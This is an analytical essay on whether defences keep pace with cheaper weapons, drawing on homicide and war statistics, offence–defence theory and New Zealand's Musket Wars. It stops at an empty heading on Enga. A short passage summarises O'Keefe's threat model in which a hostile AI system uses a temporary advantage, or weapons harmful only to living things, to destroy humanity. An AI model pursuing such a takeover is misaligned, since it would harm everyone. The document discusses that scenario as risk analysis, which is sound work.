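# Do societies' defences keep pace with cheaper means of harm?

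## What would it mean for defences to keep pace?

Weapons and other means of harm have grown cheaper and more destructive for centuries, yet in many places the chance of being killed by another person has fallen over much of the same period. Historians, criminologists and scholars of war have variously credited stronger states and police, changed norms, better medicine, safer product design and the scarcity of the worst weapons. How much each factor contributed matters more now because artificial intelligence may give far more people the skills to do serious harm, which would affect a decline due to better surgery differently from one due to the scarcity of enriched uranium.

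A defence, in the broad sense, is anything that lowers the harm attackers do. Laws, police, taboos, ambulance services, locked cockpit doors and permits for buying explosives all count. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a new technology often brings a new danger, and society then adjusts to it. One of its examples is collisions between cars and pedestrians in the United Kingdom, which rose and later fell, partly because pedestrians grew more careful and partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Whether defences against deliberate attack follow the same pattern depends first on what counts as keeping pace.

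### Four factors

The yearly deaths from any one means of harm are the product of four numbers:

deaths per year = people able to attack × attempt rate × share of attempts that succeed × deaths per success

The attempt rate is the share of people able to carry out an attack who try to do so in a given year. Suppose that a million people could carry out an attack, that one in 100,000 of them tries each year, that one attempt in five succeeds, and that each success kills five people. That makes ten attempts, two successes and ten deaths a year. Now suppose that ten times as many people could carry out the attack and that each success kills twice as many.

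| Factor | Before | After | Defences that mainly lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to attack | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | control of materials, licensing, products that are hard to misuse |
| Attempt rate per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | norms, threat of punishment, courts that settle disputes |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | guards, detection, stronger buildings, software repairs |
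| Deaths per success | 5 | 10 | emergency medicine, evacuation, backup systems |
| Deaths per year | 10 | 200 | |

If the two increases are not reversed, defences must cut the attempt rate and the share of attempts that succeed by a combined factor of twenty to return to ten deaths. They could do this by cutting the attempt rate fourfold and the success share fivefold, or by cutting the success share alone from one in five to one in a hundred.

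The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If access doubles every two years and nothing else changes, a twentyfold improvement in defence keeps deaths below their original level for a little under nine years. A single reform, however good, only delays the return to that level by a fixed time if the threat keeps growing.

Some defences belong in more than one row. Police deter some attackers and interrupt others, so they affect both the attempt rate and the success share. Bernardi and colleagues sort measures by when they interrupt the chain of events: avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence (used more narrowly than above) prevents that use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the harm that follows. They put punishment under avoidance. It comes after a crime, but its main use is to discourage further crimes.

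In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) build nine models of cyberattack on nearly the same four factors as the breakdown above. They start with the number of people who attack, not the number who could, and they count economic damage instead of deaths. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated damage above a baseline without AI, and no single factor drove the increase. For one model, they also asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would raise each factor, and the answers varied much more for quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) than for probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which seems right, since several of the inputs are close to guesswork.

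The multiplication works only if the newcomers resemble the people who already had access. Suppose the original million were trained chemists and the nine million newcomers are amateurs who succeed one time in fifty. The yearly toll is then 38 rather than 200. The multiplication could also underestimate the toll, since years of training may screen out some of the people most inclined to attack. An AI tool that gave amateurs the skill they lack, as well as the information, would push the figure from 38 back towards 200.

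### The offence–defence balance

Military scholars have an older way of judging whether defence is keeping up, the offence–defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. If a defender must spend three dollars to counter each dollar the attacker spends, the offence has the advantage.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its most influential form in 1978. He wrote that offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, takes "easier" to mean cheaper and more likely to work, and defines the balance as the value a state expects from attacking minus the value it expects from defending. Any technology or geography that increases this difference favours offence, while a wide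 sea between two countries reduces it. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann instead define the balance by the ratio of forces an attacker needs to win, assuming that both sides make the best use of their technology. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the comparison of attackers' and defenders' investments to computer security.

The definition is simple but very hard to apply, because inventions tend to arrive together and nobody has a reliable way to work out their combined effect. Nineteenth-century armies became much more mobile while their rifles became much deadlier, and it is unclear which change mattered more. The same invention can also favour attack for one country and defence for its neighbour. Fearon points out that even the tank is hard to classify. Germany's victories with tanks, often treated as proof that the 1930s favoured offence, may only show that its army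 learned to use tanks before the others did, which is a fact about the balance of power. Decades later, many analysts thought that the tank-heavy front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact favoured the defender.

Fearon's solution is to look at the wars themselves. Long wars of attrition in which little territory changes hands indicate that defence was strong, and short wars with decisive battles indicate the opposite. This is a sensible way to describe a period, but it risks circular reasoning. Someone who infers from a low death toll that defence was cheap cannot then use cheap defence to explain the low death toll.

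Computer security has the same difficulties and some of its own. Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that comparing costs is not enough, because the balance also depends on an operation's value to each side and the skill of the organisations involved. Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. In a policy brief for the Belfer Center at Harvard, Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. On this view, attackers look strong largely because they have simpler goals and many defenders manage their systems badly.

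*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars tend to think offence has the advantage, but have not reached a consensus. It examines only which way AI might shift the balance from here, which is a more tractable question but still a hard one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that defensive AI can shift the balance in unpredictable ways, because a tool that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

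### Average, worst case, cost and delay

"Keeping pace" can mean at least four things, and a society can achieve one without achieving the others. It can mean that average yearly deaths hold steady or fall, that the worst single event stays within some limit, that defence remains affordable relative to attack, or that the adaptation lag stays short. The adaptation lag is the time between the spread of a new means of harm and the spread of an effective defence.

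Two countries can each lose an average of ten people a year to attacks but face different risks. In one, two attacks a year kill five people each. In the other, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000. The second country has about a 95 per cent chance of recording no attack deaths in fifty years. Arguments about weapons that would let one person kill on a huge scale, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, concern the second kind of risk.

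Measuring defence by effort can also give a different result from measuring it by deaths. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes people using language models to produce plausible but false reports of security flaws. A report takes seconds to generate, but an expert may need hours or days to check it. Defence has fallen badly behind on effort here, though nobody has died. The paper says defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run.

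Defences can also fail when the balance between attack and defence favours defenders, because that balance describes what defenders could achieve with a given budget, not whether they spend it. A cheap and effective defence does not help if the people at risk do not adopt it, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes this point about companies that neglect their security.

By Fearon's measure, defence in Europe was stronger between 1648 and 1789 than between 1815 and 1914, yet wars in the earlier period were more frequent and, on average, bloodier. Fearon argues that strong offence makes war a bigger gamble. A ruler who expects a stalemate at the frontier can fight without much personal risk, whereas one who may lose the capital has reason to hesitate. In terms of the four factors, a change that made attacks more decisive may have lowered the attempt rate. This effect depends on attackers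 having something to lose, so there is little reason to think it would deter those who expect to die or remain anonymous. The calmer period also ended in the First World War, and a society that in 1913 judged its safety by average deaths would have learned little about the worst case.

Trager (2024) reaches a related result in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, using a formal model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence is very strong, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. They do worst when neither defence nor offence is very strong, because deterrence is expensive and the wars that break out are long and destructive. When offence is very strong, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. The model describes states, and the same pattern may not hold for terrorists or criminals. But it shows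 that a shift towards offence need not raise deaths in proportion, and could even lower them.

The adaptation lag is the time defences take to catch up. In the worked example, wider access causes 190 extra deaths a year until they do. A five-year lag therefore means 950 extra deaths, even if the toll then returns to ten a year and stays there. Someone who compares only the years before and after the lag will miss all of these deaths.

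*Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization for the US Army, gives some evidence of how long such delays last. It traced major weapons from the Macedonian pike to the atomic bomb and found that 15 to 20 years tended to pass between a working prototype and its adoption. Armies usually took about another 20 years to absorb the weapon fully, which included using it with confidence, coping with countermeasures and losing far fewer of their own soldiers. This second interval had barely changed in a century, although inventions were arriving faster. Armies using the arquebus, an early handgun, took about 50 years to work out that the front rank should fire and then walk to the back to reload.

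These figures measure how slowly armies learned to use new weapons, so they are not strictly adaptation lags. They are still relevant because defenders have more time when attackers learn slowly. Defenders might not get that extra time if a means of harm came with patient instruction in how to use it.

Defenders may also get a warning before a danger spreads. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between the warning and the spread an "adaptation buffer". At first a new AI capability is expensive and few people have it, but the cost of reproducing it drops quickly. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. If an effective defence takes five years to build and the buffer lasts two, people are exposed for three years. Toner wants governments to use the buffer for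 measures such as disease monitoring and better security at power and water companies, but admits that it may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once.

Most of the long historical record concerns the first test, average deaths, and the result can depend on the choice of denominator. Some studies divide deaths by the whole population, others by the number of soldiers in a battle or of people with serious wounds. Even the most familiar measure, homicides per 100,000 residents, can hide a failure. In a country of 50 million people, deaths from a new weapon might rise from 10 to 200 a year while all other homicides fall from 700 to 500. The homicide rate would drop slightly, from 1.42 to 1.40 per 100,000, even though defences against the new weapon had fallen behind and deaths from it had risen twentyfold.

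## Has violence fallen while weapons became deadlier?

In Western Europe, a resident's yearly risk of dying by homicide probably fell tenfold or more between the late Middle Ages and the 1950s, although weapons improved throughout. War deaths as a share of world population show no comparable decline. The homicide and war figures come from different sources and use different denominators, so they need to be considered separately.

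### European homicide since the thirteenth century

Royal judges visiting London in 1278 had to inquire into every homicide since the previous visit, twenty-five years earlier. Their clerks recorded 145 cases, or about six a year. In a city of some 40,000 people, that makes about 15 homicides per 100,000 residents a year. The figure for England and Wales today is about 1. Most medieval homicide rates come from dividing a count in a court roll by a rough guess at the population. Some historians think London had 80,000 inhabitants, which would halve the rate.

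In 1981 the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr plotted about thirty estimates of English homicide rates on one graph and drew a curve through them. The curve fell from 20 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the Middle Ages to 10 around 1600 and 1 in the twentieth century. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, Eisner (2003) checked the curve against national statistics for ten countries and some 390 local estimates from more than ninety publications. The older estimates come from coroners' reports, trial records and lists of people towns had banished. The regional averages below give homicides per 100,000 residents a year, and averages in parentheses are based on fewer than five estimates.

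| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | no data | 37 | (56) |
| 15th century | no data | 45 | 46 | 16 | (73) |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | (6) | 24 | 11 | (32) |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | (8) | 9 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
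| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Across all regions, the average drops from 41 in the fifteenth century to 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth and 3.2 in the eighteenth. It only roughly halves over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries combined, to 1.4.

The fall seems to have begun in north-western Europe. English rates were mostly below 10 homicides per 100,000 people by the reign of Elizabeth I, but nobody can date the start of the English decline because hardly any usable records survive from between the late fourteenth century and the mid-sixteenth. Amsterdam's rate may have halved during the sixteenth century, from about 40 to about 20. Stockholm, Arboga and Turku, all then in the Swedish kingdom, still had rates of 30 to 60 around 1600. Scandinavian rates then dropped very steeply from about 1620, and Sweden's rate was 1.3 in 1754, according to its new national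 death statistics. Italy lagged by about two centuries, and Rome's rate was still above 10 around 1840. Eisner (2001), in *Modernization, self-control and lethal violence*, placed the start of the "unequivocal decline" in Europe as a whole in the early seventeenth century.

Homicide rates also rose for decades at a time during the long decline. They increased sharply in England, Scandinavia and France between the 1580s and the 1610s, and rose again in Sweden between the 1790s and the 1840s.

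The medieval figures are the least reliable in the series and could be too high or too low. Most killers never appeared in court, and a comparison of body inspections with trial records in Amsterdam suggests that perhaps only one homicide in ten led to a suspect being brought before a judge. Prosecution later became more efficient, so this undercount alone would make the table understate the decline.

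Historians' choices, by contrast, have often inflated early homicide rates. Martin Schüßler's rates for medieval Nuremberg run from 20 to 65 per 100,000 people, but they leave out every year for which the town's register lists no killing. Many of those years have entries for other crimes, and including them lowers the average to about 7.5. A much-cited rate of 110 for Oxford in the 1340s rests on only four years of coroners' rolls, from a town of about 6,000 people. The historian had six years of rolls but set aside the first and last, which had far fewer killings, as incomplete. Rates for small towns are also erratic, since two killings in a town of 2,000 make a rate of 100. In Sweden, part of the eighteenth-century drop came from a legal reform that narrowed the definition of manslaughter.

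These corrections are large, but not nearly large enough to remove the decline. A rate of 7.5 for medieval Nuremberg is still six times the rate for Germany and Switzerland in 1975–94. The decline also appears without medieval data. James Cockburn's unbroken series for the county of Kent starts in 1560 with three to six indicted homicides per 100,000 people and ends in 1985 with 0.3 to 0.7. It seems safe to say that homicide fell a great deal after 1600, and that nobody knows the fourteenth-century rate to within a factor of three.

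The long fall in homicide ended around 1950, when Western European rates were about 0.4 to 0.6 per 100,000 people, the lowest Eisner could find for any Western society. Homicide rates roughly doubled by the early 1990s, while recorded assault and robbery rose much faster. Homicide has since fallen again in most of the region.

### Guns became cheaper while homicide fell

Handguns spread across Europe during the centuries of steepest decline in homicide. The economic historian Philip Hoffman found that the prices of cannon, muskets and pistols fell relative to those of other goods in Western Europe from the late Middle Ages to the end of the eighteenth century, as gunmakers became more productive. The average homicide rate in Eisner's data fell by a factor of about thirteen between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries.

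The economist Carlisle Moody has argued that deadlier weapons helped to reduce violence. A strong young man could expect to win a fight with knives or staffs. Once his opponent might be carrying a loaded pistol under a coat, strength mattered less, and some would-be attackers held back. Moody looked for abrupt changes of direction in European homicide data and found some that coincided with the appearance of concealable firearms. If he is right, cheaper weapons made more people able to attack, but so many fewer of them tried that violence fell overall.

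Matching dates are weak evidence, because governments, religion and literacy were also changing in this period. The geography fits badly too, since Italian homicide rates stayed high long after England's had fallen, even though Brescia, in northern Italy, was one of Europe's great gunmaking centres. In Kent, most killers used blades in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, and by the mid-nineteenth century most victims died from beatings. If people had routinely carried pistols, they would presumably have shot each other more often when fights did break out.

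The early modern record shows that cheaper weapons don't always bring more killing. It is a weaker test of whether defences can cope with deadlier weapons, because an early pistol was not much deadlier than a knife in the quarrels that fill the court rolls. It fired one shot, took time to reload and often misfired. Revolvers and repeating rifles came in the nineteenth century, when homicide in England and Sweden had already fallen to one or two per 100,000 people. Factories made these weapons in huge numbers, yet homicide rates in northern Europe fell by at least another half between the 1880s and the 1950s. The weapons' effect on killing is hard to see in those figures, though access to them varied widely between countries.

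### Homicide in the United States to 2026

The United States is a harder case, since it has more civilian guns than people. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 murder rate at 4.1 per 100,000 inhabitants, down from 6.6 in 2022. The 2025 rate ties with those of 1955 and 1956 as the lowest since the bureau's national estimates began in 1936. It fell 18.5 per cent from 2024, the largest one-year drop in the series.

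In *Homicide Likely Reaching a New Historic Low* (2026), the Council on Criminal Justice, a Washington think tank, had projected a rate of about 4.0, which it expected to be the lowest since at least 1900. The final figure was slightly higher. Comparisons that far back also mix different counts, because the FBI counts murder and non-negligent manslaughter, while the older health statistics cover all homicides. In OPB's *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low* (2026), the crime analyst Jeff Asher says that the health data are good back to about 1930, and that rates in a few years of the 1950s were slightly lower than in 2025.

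This caveat may soon stop mattering, because homicides are still falling. In thirty large cities they fell by a further 18 per cent in the first half of 2026 from the same months of 2025, and the FBI's preliminary national count fell by 23 per cent. If homicides fall at a similar rate in the second half of the year, the 2026 murder rate will be between 3.2 and 3.4. The thirty cities were not a representative sample, and homicides rose in eight of them, including San Francisco and Dallas.

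Adam Gelb, the Council's president, said in ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026) that the cause of the decline was "about as clear as a glass of milk". The following month the Council brought together four dozen scholars from criminology, economics, public health and other fields. They rated the contribution of nearly fifty possible causes to the decline since 2022 as major, limited, or little or none, and could leave a cause unrated.

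The scholars surveyed did not agree on a main cause. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *What's Driving the Homicide Decline?* (2026), only the easing of pandemic disruption was rated "major" by more than half of them, at 57 per cent. In the Council's *Leading Scholars Identify Likely Drivers of the Historic U.S. Homicide Decline* (2026), 91 per cent saw at least a limited contribution from community violence intervention, in which local workers approach the people at highest risk of shooting or being shot. The share was 83 per cent for the end of pandemic disruption, and the same for focused deterrence, which combines police warnings with offers of help, both aimed at a small number of high-risk people and groups. It was 75 per cent for local government capacity and 68 per cent for proactive policing. Immigration enforcement, National Guard deployments and increased pretrial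 detention had little support.

A poll like this records informed opinion, but the scholars could easily all be wrong. Their favourite explanation, recovery from the pandemic, could account for a return to the 2019 homicide rate of 5.0, but it leaves the further 18 per cent fall unexplained. Local programmes don't easily explain the decline either, because homicide fell in cities with very different policies.

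The murder rate rose by almost a third in 2020 and fell by more than a third between 2022 and 2025. Guns last for decades, so the national stock cannot have shrunk nearly that much. Even in a heavily armed country, then, the murder rate can change a great deal in a few years while the means of killing stay roughly the same. Since it can rise quickly as well as fall, a low rate reached quickly may not last.

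### Deaths in war since 1400

Homicide statistics leave out war and genocide, so they can't show on their own whether people became safer from one another. Eisner's average homicide rate for Germany and Switzerland in 1925–49 is 1.4 per 100,000, although the German state murdered millions of people in those years.

The fall in war deaths after 1950 looks more like a return to normal than a new era. Roland noted in *Technology and War* (1997) that war killed fewer people in the second half of the twentieth century even as it became technically more lethal. Yearly deaths fell by 82 per cent between 1950 and 1995, which Roland credits to nuclear weapons. But the Korean War began in 1950, and a comparison that starts at a peak will nearly always show a decline. As a share of world population, war deaths in the 1990s were back at about the level of the early nineteenth century.

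*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) uses a graph of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate swings wildly from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when soldiers fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. If technology governed the death rate, the steady improvement of weapons should have produced a trend. Similarly, the price of computing power has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, and the price of sequencing a human genome by six, without a matching surge in damage from cyberattacks or biological attacks. Tabarrok concludes that people who expect AI to upset the balance between offence and defence carry a heavy burden of proof.

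Tabarrok tentatively explains the stability by arguing that attackers also have to defend. An invading army must hold the territory it takes, and hackers have to secure their own machines. A technology that makes invasion easier therefore makes every state both more able to invade and more vulnerable to invasion, so their relative power may change little.

A related argument is that the more damage a cheap new weapon could do, the more its potential victims will pay for defences, so the potential damage is only an upper limit on the actual damage. Rifles accurate at several hundred metres made it far easier to shoot a president, and the government responded with armoured cars, bulletproof glass and larger security details. Similarly, a navy that could lose a ten-billion-dollar aircraft carrier to ten thousand dollars' worth of drones will buy any working counter-drone system that costs less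 than the carrier.

This is plausible for presidents and aircraft carriers, but it holds only if an adequate defence exists at an affordable price and the defender buys it in time. In 1963 a rifleman killed John F. Kennedy as he rode in an open car, though accurate rifles had been on sale for generations. The argument also works best when one owner bears the whole loss and can pay for protection. A shopper in a crowded market has as much to lose as a president but no security detail. Even where the argument works, defence may keep deaths flat but fall behind on cost, because spending on protection can rise year after year.

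Tabarrok's explanation, that attackers must also defend, covers fewer cases than the conclusion about AI, as Wei Dai observed in a comment on Tabarrok's post. The explanation holds for states and for criminals who hope to keep their gains, but not for someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered pathogen, because that person is not defending anything. Another commenter, Ben Stewart, made a similar distinction between wars and attacks by small groups, with improvised bombs as the main example of a cheap weapon that requires a costly defence.

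In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, O'Keefe agrees that the absence of a trend is interesting but gives four reasons for finding it less reassuring. The first is that the offence–defence balance describes a particular pair of opponents, usually two states and some territory between them, and worldwide deaths are at best loosely related to it. Wars may be more frequent when offence dominates, but they can last longer when defence does, and the First World War was enormously bloody even though defence dominated. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, whereas 100,000 years ago the four strongest groups surely held far less than 1 per cent. This looks more like the result of a long series of successful conquests than a stable balance. Fearon's finding that European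 wars were bloodier when defence was stronger is another reason not to infer the balance from death tolls.

The second reply is that a favourable long-run average does not help the societies destroyed along the way. Stronger neighbours have wiped out many states and peoples during a temporary advantage. The conquerors may later have had to defend themselves against the same weapons, but that was too late to help their victims. If humanity ever faced a hostile AI system, a temporary advantage might be enough for the system to destroy it.

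O'Keefe's third point is that an AI system may have less reason than a state to develop defences against its own weapons. States expect rivals to copy their weapons, so they have a reason to develop countermeasures. An AI system might instead use weapons that threaten only living things, for example by making the air unbreathable, and would then have little to fear from retaliation in kind. Tabarrok's argument relies on the incentive to develop countermeasures, which such an attacker would lack only if it no longer needed people to maintain it.

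The fourth reply is based on the graph itself. On O'Keefe's reading, no war before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of world population, but several later wars did, and wars above 20 per 100,000 steadily became more common. Tabarrok says that later wars have stayed close to the range set between 1400 and 1650. Both descriptions can be true because the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, was so destructive that nothing matched it for about 300 years. Later wars look unremarkable against a baseline that ends in 1650 and includes it, but the worst wars have clearly become worse if the baseline ends in 1600. Because the result depends so much on one war, it is not strong evidence for either side.

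A reader of O'Keefe's essay suggested that the peaks may also have risen because wars became more synchronised. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5 per cent of the country's people, but it barely affects the world total. The world wars killed a smaller share of many of the populations involved, but so many countries fought at once that the global rate rose sharply. For example, suppose ten regions with equal populations each lose 4 per cent of their people in one war per century. If the wars come in different decades, each kills 400 people per 100,000 of world population. If all ten happen at once, they kill 4,000 per 100,000, even with the same weapons and the same total deaths over the century.

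O'Keefe called this a good point, and it does weaken the inference from higher peaks to more destructive technology. But it is less reassuring about the worst case, because when regions fight at the same time, fewer neighbours are at peace to take in refugees and help rebuild. Railways, steamships, alliances and empires helped to synchronise wars, and these also came partly from technology.

### Armies spread out as weapons improved

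As weapons became deadlier, soldiers' deaths did not rise in proportion, partly because armies spread out. Trevor Dupuy, an American officer and military historian, estimated that each soldier in a ground army had about 10 square metres in antiquity, about 200 by Napoleon's time, nearly 2,500 in the First World War and about 27,500 in the Second.

A shell that hits everyone within 30 metres covers roughly 2,800 square metres. Fired into an ancient formation, it would have struck about 280 soldiers. At the density of First World War armies it would have struck one, and at that of Second World War armies, usually nobody. Dispersion alone could cancel a more than thousandfold increase in the harm a weapon would do to a packed crowd. Dupuy found that the share of an army killed or wounded in a day of battle tended to fall over the same period, despite the vast growth in firepower.

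That finding measures casualties per soldier engaged per day, so it is compatible with a rising toll for whole wars. Ancient battles usually ended within a day, while the Battle of the Somme lasted four and a half months, so a lower daily rate could still add up to more than a million casualties. Civilians cannot disperse as soldiers can, because cities depend on people living close together, and bombing in the Second World War killed hundreds of thousands of them. Dispersal also took a long time to develop, and many soldiers died in the meantime because armies were still advancing in dense lines against rifles and machine guns in 1914.

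### Is the peace since 1945 a trend?

The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War, and Western Europe, where they had fought for centuries, has had no war between states since 1945. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this "long peace" a central part of *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that violence of nearly every kind has declined. He attributes the decline in war partly to democracy, trade and international organisations. Statisticians have since argued over whether war has declined at all.

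Trends in war deaths are hard to judge because the deaths are fat-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the total. Most wars kill thousands or tens of thousands of people, and a few kill tens of millions. An average over a few decades therefore depends mainly on whether the period includes one of the largest wars. Suppose that wars on the scale of the Second World War begin at random, once a century on average. The chance of going 80 years without one is then about 45 per cent, and a lull would have to last about 300 years before the probability of its happening by chance fell below 5 per cent. If such wars had instead begun every 30 years on average, an 80-year gap would have only a 7 per cent chance. The strength of the evidence for a long peace therefore depends on how dangerous the world was before it, and the period from 1914 to 1945 is a very small sample.

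Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied this problem using data on wars over the past two thousand years. They used methods designed for extreme events and allowed for the fact that a war cannot kill more people than exist. They estimated that the true average toll of a war was roughly three times the average in the historical record, because the record is likely to be missing the largest wars that could happen. They also found no trend in the gaps between major wars. Very large wars are so far apart that seventy years without one is weak evidence of a decline. Pinker replied that his book describes a decline that has already happened and does not promise that it will continue.

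Aaron Clauset studied a shorter and more reliable record, the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Wars in the deadliest quarter became less frequent, with 19 in the 117 years before 1940 and five in the 64 years afterwards. Clauset then simulated many alternative histories in which the risk of war never changed. Periods as violent as 1914 to 1939, and lulls as long as the one that followed, occurred often enough in the simulations that neither was strong evidence of a change in risk. He estimated that the current lull would need to last at least another 100 to 140 years before it could be statistically distinguished from chance.

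If 24 large wars were scattered at random over those 181 years, five or fewer would fall in the last 64 years about one time in ten. That suggests a decline but falls short of the usual standard of evidence. Five is also about the number one would expect if the risk of a large war had halved, so the data don't rule out a decline, as some headlines about Clauset's paper implied. Céline Cunen, Nils Hjort and Håvard Nygård later analysed nearly the same wars, using the full range of sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and found signs that wars became less deadly from about 1950.

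Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), objected to dividing war deaths by world population, because population growth elsewhere lowers the result without making any war less violent. He instead counted how often states used force against the countries they were realistically able to fight. That rate showed no long decline through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and fell only after the end of the Cold War. Once a war had started, it was about as likely as ever to grow into a very large one. This second finding is more troubling because it suggests that states have recently found ways to start fewer wars but not to keep them small.

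Average deaths from war have been much lower in the decades since 1945 than in the three decades before, whether or not the statistics support expecting this to last. But the record gives little reason to rule out the worst case, another world war.

### Organised violence in 2025

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its series began in 1946. Thirteen were wars, defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year. Eight of the 65 were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. These included the conflicts between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan.

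Organised violence of three kinds killed about 244,600 people, though some summaries do not distinguish between them. Armed groups and governments killed about 76,500 people in one-sided attacks on civilians, more than five times as many as in 2024. Most of that increase came from Sudan, mainly from the massacres that followed the fall of the city of El Fasher. Fighting between non-state groups, such as Mexican drug cartels, killed about 14,500, the fewest since 2013. Subtracting both from the total leaves about 153,600 deaths in conflicts involving states. This is consistent with the programme's estimate that the 94,700 deaths in the war in Ukraine were about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths.

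*Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), an overview from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, uses the same programme's data but gives more than 255,000 deaths and lists the El Fasher massacre among the main causes of high battle-related deaths. Treating the whole total as battle deaths would overstate them by well over half. In 2025, all organised violence killed about 3 people per 100,000, and conflicts involving states killed just under 2, based on a world population of about 8.2 billion.

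## What happened when a deadlier weapon arrived suddenly?

Guns spread through Europe over several centuries, so laws and customs had time to change. But guns became common within a generation in New Zealand after about 1818 and in the Enga highlands of Papua New Guinea after 1990. War deaths rose steeply in both places and took about fifteen years or more to come down.

### New Zealand's Musket Wars

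Before Europeans came, Māori tribes often fought one another, usually in autumn, once they had stored food for the winter. Warriors fought hand to hand with clubs, and according to NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history website, relatively few people died.

The first muskets made little difference. They were unreliable and slow to reload, so trained men with clubs could beat men with guns. When the northern tribe Ngāpuhi first took muskets into battle, in about 1807, Ngāti Whātua warriors with traditional weapons overwhelmed them.

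That changed once Ngāpuhi had enough guns. Their war parties raided across the North Island from 1818, and in 1821 their leader Hongi Hika acquired 300 muskets. Over the next few years he led large armies as far as Rotorua. His opponents retreated into their pā, fortified villages whose palisades and raised fighting platforms worked well against clubs but left defenders exposed to gunfire. In 1825 Ngāpuhi fought Ngāti Whātua again, at Te Ika-a-Ranganui, and this time won.

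Nobody counted the dead, but a common estimate for the wars as a whole is about 20,000, and some estimates are twice as high. The population was perhaps 100,000. Spread over twenty years, 20,000 deaths come to about 1,000 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 25 times Eisner's average homicide rate for fifteenth-century Europe. The victors also enslaved or drove out many others.

Tribes without muskets had to buy them or risk the same fate. They sold flax, potatoes and pork to European traders, and by the 1830s most warriors had a gun, according to the historian Matthew Wright in an extract reproduced in *Musket Wars Wright and Ballara* (2009). They also redesigned their forts, digging trenches and firing pits behind the palisades and adding projecting corners from which defenders could shoot along the walls at attackers. After these changes, attackers no longer won easily.

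Equal armament and exhaustion best fit the timing of the peace. By the early 1830s, tribes could expect to lose more and gain less from a long campaign, while European diseases were killing the people they needed to grow food and fight. The two causes are hard to separate because both built up over the same years.

Christianity spread widely only in the 1830s, partly through captives whom Ngāpuhi had freed, so it probably came too late to start the decline in fighting. It may have given chiefs a way to stop fighting without looking weak. Missionaries helped to settle a battle at Kororāreka in 1830, but two years later one of them, Henry Williams, sailed with a Ngāpuhi expedition to Tauranga and could not prevent the fighting there. Britain is even less likely to have started the decline. Its first resident official, James Busby, arrived in 1833 without soldiers, and it proclaimed sovereignty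 only in 1840, when the worst of the wars were over. British rule may have helped to stop the wars from starting again.

The new balance of arms did not protect the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, who had renounced war. In 1835 two tribes from the mainland invaded the islands and killed or enslaved them.

Some historians give muskets a smaller role in the wars. Angela Ballara argues that the wars were about custom and settling old scores, and would have happened without muskets or any contact with Europeans, according to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*. New Zealand Books' review of her book, *Taua*, welcomes this as a correction to an earlier history that blamed an innate Māori desire for revenge and relied on early European writers who thought Māori were savages. Ballara and James Belich also stress the potato, a European import that produced enough surplus food for war parties to travel long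 distances. Wright adds that captives tended the potato fields, which freed more men to raid and take more captives.

Much of this concerns why the wars began and how far they reached. Ballara accepts that muskets made them more destructive, which is what matters for the question of defence. But some of the extra deaths were due to the potato, a new crop that let more men fight for longer, and there is no good way to work out how many deaths it caused.

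### Rifles in Enga

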